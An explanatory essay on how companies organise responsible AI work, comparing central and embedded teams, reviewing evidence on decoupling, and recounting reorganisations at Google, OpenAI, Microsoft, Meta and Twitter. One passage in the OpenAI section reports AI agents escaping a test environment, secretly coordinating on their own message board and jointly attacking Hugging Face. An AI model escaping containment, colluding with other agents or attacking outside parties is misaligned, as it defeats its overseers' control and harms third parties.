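# Organising responsible AI inside companies: roles, team structures and the evidence on what works

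## The problem these structures try to solve, and the evidence about them

Responsible AI is work inside an organisation to find and reduce the harms its AI systems may cause, including unfairness, danger, opacity and loss of privacy. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute HAI, defines it more broadly to include whether a system performs as its makers intended. Since about 2018, companies that build or use AI have hired people for this work, set up committees and written procedures. These arrangements differ a good deal between companies, but they address a common problem, which is that the knowledge needed to judge an AI product is spread among several people with different training, managers and reasons to want it released.

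### One release and five kinds of knowledge

In an invented example, an American company runs a study app and plans to add a chatbot companion for users aged 13 to 17. The chatbot has a name and a personality, remembers earlier conversations, and messages users who have stayed away for two days. The product team (the engineers, designers and managers who build it) wants to release it in six weeks.

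The engineer knows how the system behaves and what the team could change in six weeks. If the safety filter checks each message separately, it will catch an explicit question about self-harm but miss a user's mood worsening over forty messages. The engineer can explain this, but does not know whether fourteen-year-olds often hold forty-message conversations late at night.

The user researcher, who studies how people use the product, knows more about that. Interviews with thirty teenagers suggest that some do talk to the chatbot at night and a few feel guilty when they leave its messages unanswered. But thirty volunteers are too few to show how often something serious would happen among a million users, and the children most at risk may be those whose parents never signed the consent form.

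The lawyer knows which parts of the design the company could be sued over, and these have changed within the last few months. New York's new law prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can sue, and the penalties include shutting the chatbot down. Companies must block several features, including pretending to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). California passed its own laws in September. They require developers to assess a chatbot's risks to children, show what they did about those risks and submit to an independent audit. They also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

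A lawful feature can still harm people, so the ethicist asks what the company owes a lonely child, whether comfort now justifies dependence later, and whether a thirteen-year-old can meaningfully agree to the terms of service. Standard safety tests give little help with these questions. Stanford HAI describes an analysis of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, a companion app, that found harms arising from the relationship itself. Most AI safety frameworks omit these harms because their designers were thinking of false or toxic outputs. But the ethicist cannot determine through moral argument whether the filter works.

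The business manager knows why the company wants the feature, has the figures on subscriptions and rival products, and knows which other project would lose its engineers if this one ran two months late. The manager may also have a bonus that depends on the release.

These five people disagree about the message sent after two days of absence. It is an afternoon's work for the engineer and the main source of return visits for the manager. The lawyer wants to know whether it amounts to posing as a friend. That depends partly on how children interpret it, which the researcher has seen, and partly on whether the engineer can reword or disable it for minors. Even if the lawyer clears it, the ethicist may object that it works by exploiting loneliness. Any of them deciding alone would have to guess at facts that a colleague already knows.

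Professional background also affects which ethical problems people notice. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or oversee AI systems against human trafficking, in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. The interviewees shared a commitment to fighting exploitation, yet their professions and workplaces led them to recognise some issues as ethical problems and miss others. Some of the issues looked purely technical. For example, developers have used certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work, so the choice of data also determines who falls under suspicion. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot show how common such blind spots are in commercial product teams, but they suggest that teams need people with different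 training, as well as good intentions, to notice ethical problems.

Approval from every department does not guarantee a sound decision. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots allowed romantic roleplay with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters text carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It later called their inclusion an error, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. It is unclear from the published accounts what the reviewers read, how much time they had or whether anybody objected, so we cannot tell which step failed.

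### From principles to procedures

Most companies first produced a statement of principles. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites three surveys of such documents, which counted 74, 84 and more than 60 sets of principles. The documents largely agreed at a high level but gave little indication of what anyone should do in practice. Public anger at technology companies, the "techlash" of 2018, had added to the pressure on them. Companies hired experts to develop ethics in-house, and critics soon accused them of "ethics washing", meaning a show of concern that leaves the business unchanged. Rakova and colleagues point out that corporate privacy, legal compliance and diversity work had already gone through the same sequence, from principles to dedicated jobs to doubts about whether the jobs achieved anything.

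In the early years, volunteers did much of the practical work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies, describes developers who came upon biases "by happenstance" or started a fairness check after a chat at the water cooler. A champion is a member of a product team who promotes responsible AI there alongside another main job. From about 2023, researchers increasingly found specialists, people of any discipline whose main job is responsible AI. Some specialists belong to a central team that serves the whole company. Others are embedded in a product or research team and usually report to its manager.

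Companies then added required procedures. A launch review is a mandatory check of a planned release that ends in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Decision rights are the written rules on who may approve, delay or stop a release, and who may overrule them. Escalation means passing an unresolved disagreement to someone with more authority. In the study app, the ethicist and the manager might escalate their disagreement over the two-day message to a vice-president, if the company has decided which vice-president handles such disputes.

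Recent surveys suggest that such arrangements are spreading. Stanford HAI reports that, in a poll of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, AI governance roles grew by 17% in 2025 and the share of businesses without a responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. The average company still scored only 2.3 on a four-point maturity scale, where 2 means it is still integrating its practices. The poll had no respondents from China. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that responsibility is also moving from data and analytics departments to dedicated governance staff.

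### Decoupling, and three senses of "working"

Critics suspect AI companies of what sociologists have long called decoupling, which means having formal policies and structures that do not affect what the organisation does. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of them responsible AI workers at technology companies. It illustrates decoupling with the example of a school principal who introduces a formal scheme to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

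Decoupling takes two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, staff ignore the policy. For example, the study app's handbook demands a child-safety assessment, but the product team releases the chatbot without one. In means–ends decoupling, staff follow the policy faithfully, but doing so does little to achieve its purpose. Every team completes the assessment, for instance, and the chatbots are no safer. Bromley and Powell argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential form, because outside pressure now pushes organisations to do what their policies promise. Ali and colleagues think it is likely in AI ethics because the results of the work are so hard to measure.

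Decoupling is a matter of degree and need not involve bad faith. For instance, whether publishing principles counts as ethics washing depends on whether the company turns them into regular practice, according to *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI.

It follows that a claim that some structure "works" can mean at least three things.

| What happens | In the study app | Evidence that would establish it |
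|---|---|---|
| The company adopts a practice | The team completes a child-safety assessment before release | Records of assessments, set against a list of all releases |
| A product decision changes | The team removes the two-day message for minors | The plan before and after, and grounds for thinking the assessment caused the change |
| Harm falls | Fewer teenagers become dependent on the chatbot or come to grief through it | Rates of harm among users, compared with a good estimate of the rates without the change |

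A company can adopt responsible AI practices without changing its decisions. A team can complete an assessment after it has settled the design, or read the findings and release the product anyway. In a survey of algorithm auditors by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, cited by Ali and colleagues, 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. In their interviews for *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) treated new practices and changes to products as separate questions, and found "significant decoupling" between the two. When a product does change after a review, the product team may already have planned the change.

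A changed decision also does not establish that harm falls. Teenagers who give a false age will still receive the two-day message. If the company responds with strict age checks, it must collect more personal data about children, which may replace one harm with another. Stanford HAI notes several recent studies in which improving one dimension of responsible AI worsened another, such as improving privacy but reducing fairness. Teenagers whom the company shuts out may also move to a worse chatbot, where they will not appear in the company's records.

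Harm is also hard to count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, the year so many companies adopted policies. People also used far more AI in 2025, and the database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases, so the rise does not mean the policies failed. In the McKinsey poll, the share of companies crediting their policies with a drop in incidents rose by eight percentage points, according to IAPP. Yet among companies in the same poll that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. None of these figures comes from comparing similar companies with and without a given structure, so none can separate the effect of a policy from everything else that changed.

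### How the 2026 review was made

The broadest evidence on responsible AI inside companies is the review by Deng and colleagues, published in August 2026. They included peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to August 2025 based on interviews, surveys, workshops or similar research with people. At least some of the participants had to work in industry, and the papers had to be about AI rather than software in general.

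The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew. They searched four computer science databases by keyword, then checked the first 300 results for each query in others, such as PubMed and Web of Science. They then followed citations forwards and backwards until they found no new papers. Two of them annotated the papers and grouped the findings into themes, which the whole team discussed and revised. They read all 161 papers without help from generative AI.

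The literature is young. The reviewers found two papers from 2019 and 49 from 2024, and more than half of the total appeared in 2023 and 2024 alone. It also depends heavily on conversation:

| Method | Papers | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 participants on average |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 on average, a few with about 1,000 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 on average |
| Contextual inquiry (watching and questioning people at work) | 3 | not given |
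| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

Some papers used more than one method; 18 of the 26 that used workshops also used interviews. Interviews are useful for learning how people experience a launch review and where it stalls, but they are weak evidence of whether the review made products safer. With only two controlled experiments, the field has hardly begun to test that. The inclusion criteria narrow the evidence further, because they would have excluded a study that measured a product's behaviour before and after a company reorganised but didn't question any staff.

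### Progress and persistent problems

Deng and colleagues report progress in four areas, one of which is awareness. In studies up to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, but in later studies most could explain why they matter. Emmanuelle Vaast, whose work they cite, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, who described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. That is better evidence than most, since a difference between two separate samples may only reflect who agreed to talk.

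The work has also become more regular. Several companies now have set procedures for fairness testing, and some staff have documentation among their performance targets. Product teams have adopted open-source fairness toolkits and other tools that earlier interviewees had never heard of. Companies have also begun to consult outsiders, including users, doctors and regulatory experts, but they mostly bring users in late, to find faults in a product after the team has decided its main features.

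Nearly all of this progress is in adoption, and the remaining problems concern what happens afterwards. More than 120 of the papers describe people who don't have enough expertise to carry out their responsible AI duties. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked among the results to defend the model. Others tried to remove bias against women by deleting the data field for sex, but a model can still infer sex from other fields. More than 100 papers describe guidance too abstract for a particular product or stage of development. A fairness toolkit made for systems that sort loan applications is little help to the study app's chatbot team, which has to judge tone and manipulation over a long conversation. The reviewers also report chronic shortages of staff and money, and warn that formal roles and paperwork may become symbolic compliance.

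A count of "more than 120 papers" means that researchers in that many studies heard about a problem, not that three-quarters of companies have it. Several studies may also have drawn on staff from the same few large firms.

### The limits of the review

Most participants were Western, although the review is inconsistent about how many. It reports in one passage that 130 of the 161 papers, about 80%, included people from the United States, but in another that the American share of studies was 38.42%. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. The interview figures contain a smaller error, as the standard deviation of 25.79 is too large for a range of 12 to 55 participants. These errors do not change the general picture, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

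Most of the evidence also comes from a selected group of people describing their own work. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many who refused mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Specialists have reasons to describe their work as useful and also as poorly supported. Interviewees are usually machine-learning engineers, specialists and user researchers. Deng and colleagues say researchers have paid much less attention to product managers, lawyers and executives. In the study app example, that would leave out two of the five people and whoever settles their dispute.

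Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's practices fall within the review's subject. All nine have published studies that meet the review's inclusion criteria, and they started from a set of papers they already knew. This may have biased the selection towards their own research community, although the database searches reduce the risk. There is no sign that they were lenient towards industry, since much of the review concerns companies' failure to support responsible AI work.

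The most serious gap in the evidence is that most of the studies, apart from some papers published in 2025, concern older predictive systems, such as those that score applicants or rank content. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, where a company often builds on a model it did not train. The study app's engineers may know little about how another firm made the model behind their chatbot, and that firm may never see how teenagers use it. The firm could well be a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The reviewers say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because the speed and stakes there may produce problems that established technology companies do not have.

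## Deciding where the responsible AI team sits

Once a company employs specialists, it has to give them a manager and a place in the organisation chart. It can gather them in one team or spread them among its product teams. Any team they form also needs a home department, usually research, legal and policy, or trust and safety, which deals with abuse and harmful content on the company's services. These choices settle who hires and promotes a specialist, how much of a product the specialist sees and how early, and who can overrule the specialist's advice. Companies vary a good deal, but the usual pattern looks like this:

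| Arrangement | Who hires and promotes | What specialists see | When they see it | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | The head of responsible AI | Documents and demonstrations from many products | Often close to release | An executive above both the central team and the product team |
| Embedded specialists | The product team's manager | The plans, code and meetings of one product | From the first sketch | The same manager |
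| Central team with linked staff in each unit | The unit, the centre or both | One product closely, and others through colleagues | From the first sketch | The unit's manager, unless the centre escalates |
| Team under research | The head of research | Models in training and early test results | Before a product exists | The head of research, who also answers for the model's progress |
| Team under legal and policy | The general counsel or policy chief | Laws, complaints from regulators, and whatever product teams submit | When somebody raises a legal or political question | The general counsel or policy chief |
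| Team under trust and safety | The head of trust and safety | Reports of abuse and complaints from users | Mostly after release | The head of trust and safety, or a product executive |

The last three rows overlap with the first, since a central team has to belong to some department.

### Gathering the specialists or spreading them out

Suppose the study app's company now runs several products and employs four specialists in a central team. The chatbot team sends them its plans two weeks before release. By then the engineers have built the message sent after two days' absence, the manager has included the expected return visits in the budget, and removing the message would mean reopening a finished design. But a central team also has advantages. One of the specialists reviewed a similar reminder in the company's maths game last year and remembers the complaints from parents. The specialists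 also don't report to the chatbot's manager, so they are less likely to lose a promotion for giving an unwelcome opinion.

A central team can also delay releases. If each review takes two days, four specialists working twenty days a month can complete forty reviews. If the company plans sixty releases a month, twenty will be waiting at the end of the first month and forty at the end of the second. Managers will then press for quicker reviews, or stop describing small changes as releases. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, produced with the consultancy BCG, describes a dilemma in which a central team responsible for every use of AI in the company becomes a bottleneck, but one responsible only for recognised AI projects may miss risks from other uses.

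An embedded specialist hears about the two-day message while it is still being planned. She can propose a weekly summary that pupils open when they like, and nobody has to throw away any work. But the chatbot's manager, whose own bonus may depend on the release, writes her performance review at the end of the year. Even without being threatened, she may learn which objections are welcome and stop raising the others. She also has no colleague nearby who could tell her that her test of the safety filter was too weak.

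Many companies try to combine the benefits of central and embedded teams by using linked staff, who work in a unit but also belong to the central team. Some use champions as the links, which costs less but leaves the work to people with another main job. The most important choice is which of the two managers sets the linked specialist's pay. Organisation charts usually show a solid line to that manager and a dotted line to the other. A specialist whose pay is set by the product manager is in practice an embedded specialist who has occasional contact with the central team. If the central team sets her pay, she can disagree with the product manager without damaging her prospects, although he may stop inviting her to meetings.

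Deciding where the team sits involves a trade-off between access and independence, but a company can soften it. Access comes mostly from sitting near the work, and independence depends largely on who controls pay and promotion, so a specialist can sit with the product team and still report to the central team. Some tension will remain, because a person who shares a team's deadlines for a year tends to adopt its view of what is reasonable, even if the central team sets her pay. This version of linked staff still seems to sacrifice the least access and independence, and the study app's company could manage it with three or four people. This conclusion is based on reasoning about incentives, because the field has almost no controlled comparisons.

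### Choosing the department

Specialists in a research division can test a model during training, when researchers can still change the model itself and not only the filters around it. But they know less about how customers will use it. This option hardly exists for the study app's company and many like it, which buy their model from another firm and have no research division.

A legal department has authority that ethicists seldom have, because executives are used to lawyers telling them they cannot do something. But its first concern is the company's liability. A written finding that the company's chatbot makes lonely children more dependent could become evidence in a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to discourage staff from writing it down. The department may also pay little attention to a design that is lawful but harmful. Policy staff have a different interest, because part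 of their job is to persuade governments and the public that the company's products are safe.

Trust and safety staff see actual harm through user reports, banned accounts and calls from worried parents, but mostly after release. Their procedures are also better suited to misuse than to harm from a product that works as intended. For example, a teenager who feels guilty about ignoring a chatbot has no reason to file an abuse report.

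### Google's moves since 2024

Google has tried several of these placements in less than three years. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, the company set up a Responsible Innovation team to check internal projects against its published AI principles. The team reviewed more than 500 projects in 2023, including the chatbot Bard, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Most product teams did not have to consult it, so many of these reviews were voluntary, and the figure does not show how many risky projects went unreviewed.

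In January 2024 the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left, and Google moved 90% of its members into trust and safety, part of the global affairs division. Google said this put responsible AI at the centre of its trust and safety work. Employees wondered whether Google could still keep to its principles, and Digital Watch notes that Google gave few details of how the reviews would continue.

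Three months later Google moved other specialists closer to the engineers. In *Building for our AI future*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google was gathering all its model-building in DeepMind at the time, so specialists who stayed in Research would have had to study models built in another part of the company. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where Google was spending more on testing. Pichai expected the changes to clarify accountability and improve the feedback between models, products and users. The moves roughly divided the teams by stage, with one group beside the people who trained the models and another beside the people who dealt with finished products.

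In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters had seen an internal email and discussions on a staff message board, reported that Google would move a team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of the report, describes a team that tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Google scheduled the move for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

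Some of the team objected that they would lose independence and become worse at detecting threats. They expected to see less of the work on Gemini, Google's main family of models, and feared that this would make it harder to ask the right research questions. Formal rules cannot fully address that last worry. Google can give the team a right to request documents, but researchers have to know a document exists before they can request it, and people often find out by overhearing a conversation or reading a colleague's half-finished notes.

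Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that placing the responsibility teams nearer to one another would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products. Pichai gave a different reason in 2024, that the specialists would gain from being near the models. Both benefits are real. Someone who studies emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, would probably learn a lot from colleagues who read users' complaints. But Google's statement, at least as Blueprint for Free Speech quotes it, doesn't address the staff's main complaint, which was about what the team would lose by moving away from the developers.

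The staff's objections give only one side of the argument about independence, because DeepMind had a stake in the team's findings too. On 5 August, Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who would report directly to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu became responsible for frontier research, the Gemini app and the development of the Gemini models. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that one of those models, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release deadlines in recent months. If the team of 90 had stayed, its findings could have delayed a model that its own most senior manager urgently needed to release.

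Leaving DeepMind frees the team from that pressure but exposes it to another. Staff in a lobbying division may have to discuss findings about chemical weapons or children's mental health with legislators, so they have reason to prefer reassuring ones. The division's deadlines are less tied to model releases, but it also has less power over the engineers who would have to fix a problem. The team may therefore lose access without gaining much independence.

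It is hard to judge how strongly the staff opposed the move. Some asked to transfer to research teams that would remain in DeepMind, and Google refused. These people knew the work well and were willing to change jobs to avoid the move, which is some evidence against it. But they may also have valued DeepMind's prestige or wanted to keep publishing research, and we don't know how many of the 90 staff objected.

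These accounts date from the days before the move, so they cover what staff feared and what Google promised, not how the team has worked since September. Outsiders may have trouble finding out. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that DeepMind employees in London were frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could say in public, though the article does not concern the transfer. To judge the transfer, one would want to know how many weeks before a release the team now receives a model, and whether anyone in global affairs can edit the team's findings before the engineers read them.

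### Research and safety under one head at OpenAI

OpenAI tied its safety staff more closely to research in July 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told employees in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a report in *Wired*, adds that Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems. His work had included trying to make models behave as intended, known as alignment, and testing them for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

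If a test shows that a model gives dangerous help with a virus, Glaese, as joint head of research and safety, can move researchers onto the problem the same afternoon, whereas a separate head of safety would have to negotiate with another department. The drawback is that a joint head can settle conflicts between safety and research alone, and her superiors may never learn of them. Two separate heads who disagreed about a release would have to take the dispute to someone above them both. The uncomfortable answer to the table's question about who can overrule the specialists is therefore the person whose research they may be holding up. A place close to research does not guarantee resources either. OpenAI's earlier Superalignment team struggled to obtain the computing power the company had promised it.

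In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Responsibility passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI called the change "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

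OpenAI disputes this account. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, the day after her article appeared. The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself, all reporting to Jain, now described as head of safety. The Next Web admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added OpenAI's reply.

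Both sides agree that the work is divided by subject, so they disagree partly about what counts as a team. OpenAI has a fair case that the team survives if the subject leaders still meet, compare results and produce a joint judgement before each release. If they share a manager but write separate assessments, the word "preparedness" on the organisation chart makes little difference. Constantin argues that no single team now has an overall view, while OpenAI's reply implies that one person, Jain, has it. The spokesperson did not say whether she has the staff and time to combine the findings, which is what an outsider would most want to know.

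A company that divides AI risks by subject also needs someone to look after the risks that fall between subjects, as an incident a few weeks earlier illustrates. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's account of OpenAI's technical report, 1,200 AI agents had set up their own message board, although the test did not allow them to communicate. Some found a way out of the closed environment and shared it on the board, and about 700 then joined a coordinated attack. A cybersecurity expert would recognise the break-in. But the agents' unapproved cooperation turned one escape into an attack by hundreds, and it fits less neatly under cyber, biology or self-improvement.

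The incident happened before the reported break-up, while the preparedness team still existed, so having one team for catastrophic risk was not enough to prevent it. It therefore does not prove that OpenAI should have kept the old arrangement.

### Closures at Microsoft, Meta and Twitter

Google and OpenAI moved their specialists or divided their work. Other companies have closed teams altogether, though often some of the people stayed.

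Microsoft had a central Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules, and an Ethics and Society team, which helped designers and engineers apply them. Ethics and Society employed about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven and moved many of the others elsewhere in the company. A Microsoft executive told staff at the time that more of the work would happen inside the product teams. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the team's remaining members during a round of 10,000 job cuts. Microsoft kept the central office but lost the team that turned its rules into advice about particular designs.

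Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. Most members moved to the group that made generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. The company said they would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta. The move resembles a change from a central team to embedded specialists, and it could have let them see the products earlier. It would also have put them under managers in the part of the company under the most pressure to release products.

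After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he cut about half its staff, including nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, led the team, which had published evidence of bias in Twitter's photo-cropping tool. Twitter had given the team unusual freedom to examine its products and publish the findings, but that freedom ended under Musk. Reporting to the board might protect a team from a hostile executive, but Musk also dissolved Twitter's board.

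These cases differ. Twitter dismissed the people on its team. Microsoft moved most of its team's members elsewhere in the company and later dismissed the rest, while Meta disbanded its team but kept many of its members. Dispersing a team can preserve individual skills but still destroy what the group shared, such as test methods, a memory of past cases and a leader with access to senior executives. Reorganisation does some harm even when it abolishes nothing. The responsible AI workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed complained that frequent changes of team cut them off from the knowledge and relationships their work depended on. A company that moves its specialists for the third time in three years should take that harm into account, even if the new structure looks sensible.

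### Whether everyone's job becomes nobody's

Executives who spread specialists across the company usually say that responsibility should be everyone's job, and there is a good argument for this. The study app's engineers make hundreds of small decisions about wording, default settings and what the chatbot remembers, and no reviewer will look at most of them. If the engineers think of harm as another department's business, they will make those decisions badly. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership argues in MIT Sloan Management Review that routing a complex project through one central point of control becomes a disadvantage, and that each unit should contribute according to its own expertise.

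The usual reply is that nobody then sees the whole risk. This can happen even when every team follows the rules. Suppose the study app has ten AI features, and the company allows a team to release one if it leads to a seriously harmful conversation in no more than one in 100,000 sessions. If every feature is exactly at that limit and pupils use each one for a million sessions a day, each team will find ten harmful conversations a day and report that it has complied. Across the company there will be a hundred a day, but no team will report that total.

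Features that are acceptable separately can also cause harm together. Imagine that the app's tutor records which pupils have fallen behind so that it can offer them easier exercises. The chatbot team later gets permission to use those records to make the chatbot more encouraging. On Sunday night, the chatbot messages an anxious thirteen-year-old about a failed test and keeps the conversation going until one in the morning. One embedded specialist had approved the tutor's records, and another had approved the chatbot's friendly tone. Each was right about the feature they reviewed, but the company had not assigned anyone to check how the two would work together.

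Preventing harm in daily decisions has to be everyone's job, because only the people who make those decisions are present. Adding up the risks across products and looking for ways they combine needs particular people with access to every product. A company that abolishes its central team in the name of shared responsibility can still prevent harm in daily decisions, but it loses the people who assess the combined risks.

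Experts also tend to favour combining central and distributed management. MIT Sloan Management Review asked 12 specialists from companies, universities and other organisations whether companies should centralise the management of responsible AI in one function. Half agreed, but according to the article, 11 of the 12 favoured a combination. Paula Goldman of Salesforce thought engineering, security, product and legal staff needed to handle different parts of the work, but that working in complete independence would be unhelpful. Linda Leopold, head of responsible AI at H&M Group, wanted a central team to lead strategy, with champions elsewhere to show that responsibility belongs to everyone.

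The near-unanimity deserves some caution. The 11 seem to be the panellists who mentioned central management somewhere in their written answers, which is weaker than preferring a mixture. Several of them lead responsible AI at their own companies, and people in that position rarely call a central team unnecessary. The article's most useful advice is to define decision rights clearly, because otherwise a central team is responsible for responsible AI without having any authority over it.

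### A multinational with more than 50 units

Large groups of companies are a good place to study these problems because the head office may have little control over its units. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) studies a multinational with more than 50 business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. Each unit ran its own data systems and decided which AI to develop and release. The group's charter of principles, which included fairness, privacy and explainability, formally applied to every unit.

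The assessment ran from June 2024 to May 2025. The researchers questioned legal, digital and governance staff at group level, and data scientists, product owners and project leaders in the units. They also read policies and documentation for systems that recommend products, forecast sales or choose audiences for advertising. They reported four findings.

The units adopted the central guidance very unevenly. Much of it was advisory, with too little detail to follow and no means of enforcement, and the group was still working out how to check compliance with its charter. Whether a unit acted on the guidance depended heavily on personal relationships and having a local champion. The arrangement respected the units' autonomy but left the group with uneven safeguards and a poor view of the risks across its units.

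Teams also had trouble putting principles into practice, even when they had tools. The group had developed resources for testing fairness, explaining a model's outputs and measuring environmental impact, but people did not know which to use. Questions such as "Which RAI metrics matter for this use case?" often went unanswered. Some units measured fairness when they evaluated models, while others measured only performance. Deng and colleagues found the same difficulty in single companies, so decentralisation cannot be the only cause, though it does move people with questions further from those who could answer them.

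Practice also differed by region and type of work. Some differences were legitimate, since countries have different rules and expectations about consent and disclosure. But the units were also inconsistent about testing their systems on different demographic groups, and staff in marketing, forecasting and customer service often started from different assumptions about how much risk was acceptable. To allow the legitimate differences and stop the others, a head office needs to know the reason for each one, and this one had limited means of finding out.

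The last finding is that responsibility for oversight was split among strategy, risk, legal and engineering staff, often in different units. There was often no single route for escalating a high-risk project. When something went wrong after release, a unit might deal with it and tell nobody else. This is especially worrying in this company because the group's central staff had helped to develop more than half of the AI systems in use. A fault in a shared recommendation system could appear in several units, and each could treat it as a local problem.

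This is the closest the literature comes to testing the "nobody sees the whole" argument. It supports the argument, but the evidence is limited to one company's account of itself. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues do not name the company, but five of the nine researchers work at LVMH, the luxury goods group, and the other four at Stanford. The company chose which systems to assess and gave the researchers no direct access to code or data, so they could not check whether units with weaker procedures had less fair or less reliable models. They also left out AI that the units had bought from other firms. Their conclusion mentions an assessment across more than 50 units, but they describe their method as working in waves on selected units.

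As a remedy, they propose a version of the central team with linked units. Head office would set minimum requirements for everyone, such as documenting each model, and define a method for spotting high-risk uses. A central advisory group would supply tools and training, and the units would adapt these, monitor their own systems and report incidents. The researchers advise head offices to "prioritize visibility over control", which means knowing where the company uses AI and who evaluates it before trying to direct every project. That seems right as a first step, because a central team cannot add up risks it doesn't know about.

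They did not test the remedy, however. They compare it favourably with centralised review, which they say creates bottlenecks, but they did not study a centralised company. They also do not say who decides when a unit and head office interpret the minimum standard differently, a problem the charter had already failed to resolve. A more encouraging observation is that practice appeared more consistent where staff had explicit responsibility for documenting, reviewing or monitoring a system. Where nobody had defined the roles, people were often unsure whether the procedures applied to them. Any company could act on this observation without changing its structure.

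## Defining the roles and hiring across disciplines

When a company makes someone explicitly responsible for responsible AI, it has to decide what that person will produce. Job titles are a poor guide, since a "responsible AI lead" may write software at one company and policy at another. A role is better defined by what colleagues need from it, such as a test, a legal opinion or a decision.

### What each role produces

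| Role | Main product | For the study app's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI engineer | Tests, filters and monitoring software | A test that counts replies pressing a pupil to stay |
| User researcher | Evidence of how people use and understand the product | An account of how teenagers end conversations |
| Ethicist or social scientist | Definitions of harm, and assessments of planned products | A definition of pressure that leaves room for ordinary friendliness |
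| Policy analyst | Internal rules based on laws and standards, and advice to regulators | One rule on messages to minors that satisfies both New York and California |
| Lawyer | Opinions on what the company may do and what it risks | A view on whether "I missed you" amounts to posing as a friend |
| Programme manager | A schedule with names on it, and a list of unresolved problems | A plan that puts the test before the final design |
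| Executive lead | Priorities and decisions that bind the product teams | A decision on how long a delay the company will accept |

One person can hold several of these roles, but someone must hold each one. If nobody does the user researcher's work, the engineer will guess how teenagers end conversations and then test that guess.

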